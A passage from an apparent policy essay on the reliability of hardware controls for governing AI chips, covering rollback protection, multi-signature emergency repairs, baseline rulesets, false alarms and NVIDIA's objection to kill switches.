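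A regulator may also learn of failures more slowly than a cloud provider would. Google's engineers could see Service Control crashing on their own servers within minutes. A chip kept off the internet sends no reports, and its owner may have reasons to mislead. CNAS distinguished settings in which owners are minimally, covertly or openly hostile to the controls. A hostile owner could try to delay a rule by claiming that it crashes chips. Approvers could get more reliable evidence by running their own test fleet with the kinds of workload customers use.

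A canary would also miss a fault that depends on the date. Governed chips need accurate clocks because their rules expire, and all of those clocks reach a given date at about the same time. A rule that mishandled the last day of a leap year might work on the test fleet for months and then crash every chip within a day.

Operators usually fix a bad configuration by restoring the last known good one, as Cloudflare did in November 2025 and Azure's network gateways did automatically in September 2026. Governed chips would have to block such rollbacks, because an owner who could restore an earlier version of the rules could escape any new rule. Petrie's design therefore relies on rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number that can only rise and rejects any firmware with a lower number.

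Approvers could get around this by signing the old rules again under a higher number. If version 8 crashed, version 9 would contain the rules from version 7. They could sign version 9 in advance, which would save time in an emergency. But if someone leaked the file, any owner could install it and avoid the rules in version 8, so the approvers would have to guard it as carefully as their keys.

A chip also has to be able to load the repair. If the guarantee processor reads the faulty rule each time it starts, it could crash repeatedly before reaching the code that accepts updates. A small separate program that runs first and only checks and installs signed updates would avoid this. Without one, technicians might be unable to help, because opening the enclosure would trigger the tamper response and could destroy the chip. Even if they could reset chips by hand, 100 technicians working eight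 hours a day would need 26 days to reset 1,000,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server and ten minutes per server.

### Repairs that several parties must sign

Cloud providers can often shorten an outage by switching off the faulty check, as Google did in June 2025. On a governed chip, a prepared off switch for the rules would be the most valuable thing an attacker could steal. Letting the chip fail open after a crash would be no safer, because an owner could break a rule by crashing the checker. As a compromise between failing open and failing closed, the chip can keep running without new instructions under rules that someone has already approved, but only until its licence or ruleset expires.

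Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or an abusive government, but it can delay an urgent repair. Suppose each of five approvers has a 95% chance of reviewing and signing a repair within a day. The chance of getting enough signatures within a day is 99.9% if three are required, but 77% if all five are. These figures assume that the approvers act independently, which is unlikely if two of them are in a dispute.

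An approver might also gain from the delay. *International Security Applications* considers a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign anything and leave its rivals' chips locked while its own kept running. Letting a majority extend the current rules reduces that power, but an extension can't repair rules that crash and would help only the chips that had not yet installed those rules.

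The states involved already distrust each other's chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. A year later, Beijing denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the United States or China sent the other an urgent repair, the receiving country's engineers would probably want to study it closely before their government signed it.

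The approvers could settle some of this in advance by agreeing that an emergency repair may only undo the latest change and needs fewer signatures than a new rule. Reviewers would then only have to confirm that the repaired version matched rules they had already approved. An attacker who got enough signatures for a repair could remove a recent restriction, but could not add one or change anything older.

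Petrie and colleagues also describe a "baseline ruleset", a simple set of restrictive rules that a device would use once its licence or full rules had expired. Small computing jobs, or particular AI models that the approvers had declared safe, could keep running indefinitely. A hospital using an approved model might not notice that negotiations had failed. The baseline would help after a crash only if it ran separately from the faulty rules.

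The baseline also has to be right from the beginning. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could force owners to install a corrected baseline, so a security flaw in the original could remain open for as long as owners chose. Approvers could make the baseline so strict that a flaw would hardly matter, but then it would protect few customers during an outage. Petrie and colleagues expect baselines to be technically very difficult, and *International Security Applications* suggests they might have to come later.

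A checker can stop legitimate work by raising a false alarm as well as by crashing. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals, but this goal would be hard to meet for large training runs. If each checker wrongly blocked its chip once a year, a run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about 27 times a day.

### The dispute over single points of failure

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that chips should have no built-in control that lets someone disable them remotely. The company says such controls create "single points of failure" and would help hackers and hostile states. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It prefers defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no one weakness can shut down a system.

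NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence in its security.

The Clipper Chip supports the fear that an attacker might exploit a built-in control. Cloud outages support a part of the objection that NVIDIA hardly develops, which is that a control can fail without any attacker. Service Control failed this way, and a perfectly secure licensing system could too.

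Proponents had answered the general objection before NVIDIA published its post. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) argued that hardware controls vary widely and that some are undesirable. It cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one. This part of iPhones and MacBooks allows only legitimate operating systems to run and helps deter theft. It shows that a built-in check can work reliably on a huge number of devices. But the Secure Enclave checks locally, and a phone does not need a regulator to renew a licence to keep working.

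Petrie and colleagues propose guarding against abuse by letting anyone inspect the design, requiring several parties to approve each rule, and making it impossible to trigger the tamper response remotely. These protections largely address the concern about a secret backdoor, but they do less to prevent accidental failure. Five governments that each hold a key could still approve the same faulty program, which would then run on every device.

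Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device, running the same instructions on all of them and following the majority. This would catch a defect or a hidden backdoor in one processor, but a faulty rule could crash all three at once. To prevent that, separate teams would have to write their own versions of the checking program. These versions might sometimes disagree about a legitimate workload, which could cause more false alarms.

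NVIDIA's chips already have a form of central control. The H100 authenticates its firmware before it starts, according to NVIDIA documentation quoted by Petrie. Someone who stole the signing key could make harmful firmware look genuine, and NVIDIA could release a faulty update. Customers can now wait a month before installing an update to see whether others have trouble, but compulsory expiry would take away much of that choice. The approvers could restore some of it by keeping each old version valid for several weeks after releasing its replacement, but owners could then use those weeks to do whatever the new rule forbids.

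The danger of a sudden stop also depends on which chips the rules cover. NVIDIA notes that its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could endanger people. CNAS wrote about AI chips in data centres, and Petrie and colleagues expect to govern only the most compute-intensive AI work. Those narrower scopes exclude most of NVIDIA's examples, but data centres also run AI services that hospitals and emergency services may come to rely on. *International Security Applications* suggests applying the strictest rules to chips that develop new AI models and letting chips that run existing models fall back on a baseline. This scheme would have to prevent owners from training models on the less restricted chips.

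NVIDIA's alternative is optional software that the customer controls. A faulty version would not force a shutdown, because the customer could remove it. But the software would do little against smugglers, who could choose not to install it.

Engineers could learn much about reliability before enforcing rules on any chip. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely on existing security features and to reveal major flaws in use. If those versions only issued certificates, a crash might lose the owner a certificate rather than a day's computing, as long as the chip's data did not have to pass through the crashed processor. Such a trial would not run the code that stops a chip, so engineers would also need to let licences expire, cut off the server and send out a deliberately faulty rule on a smaller fleet.
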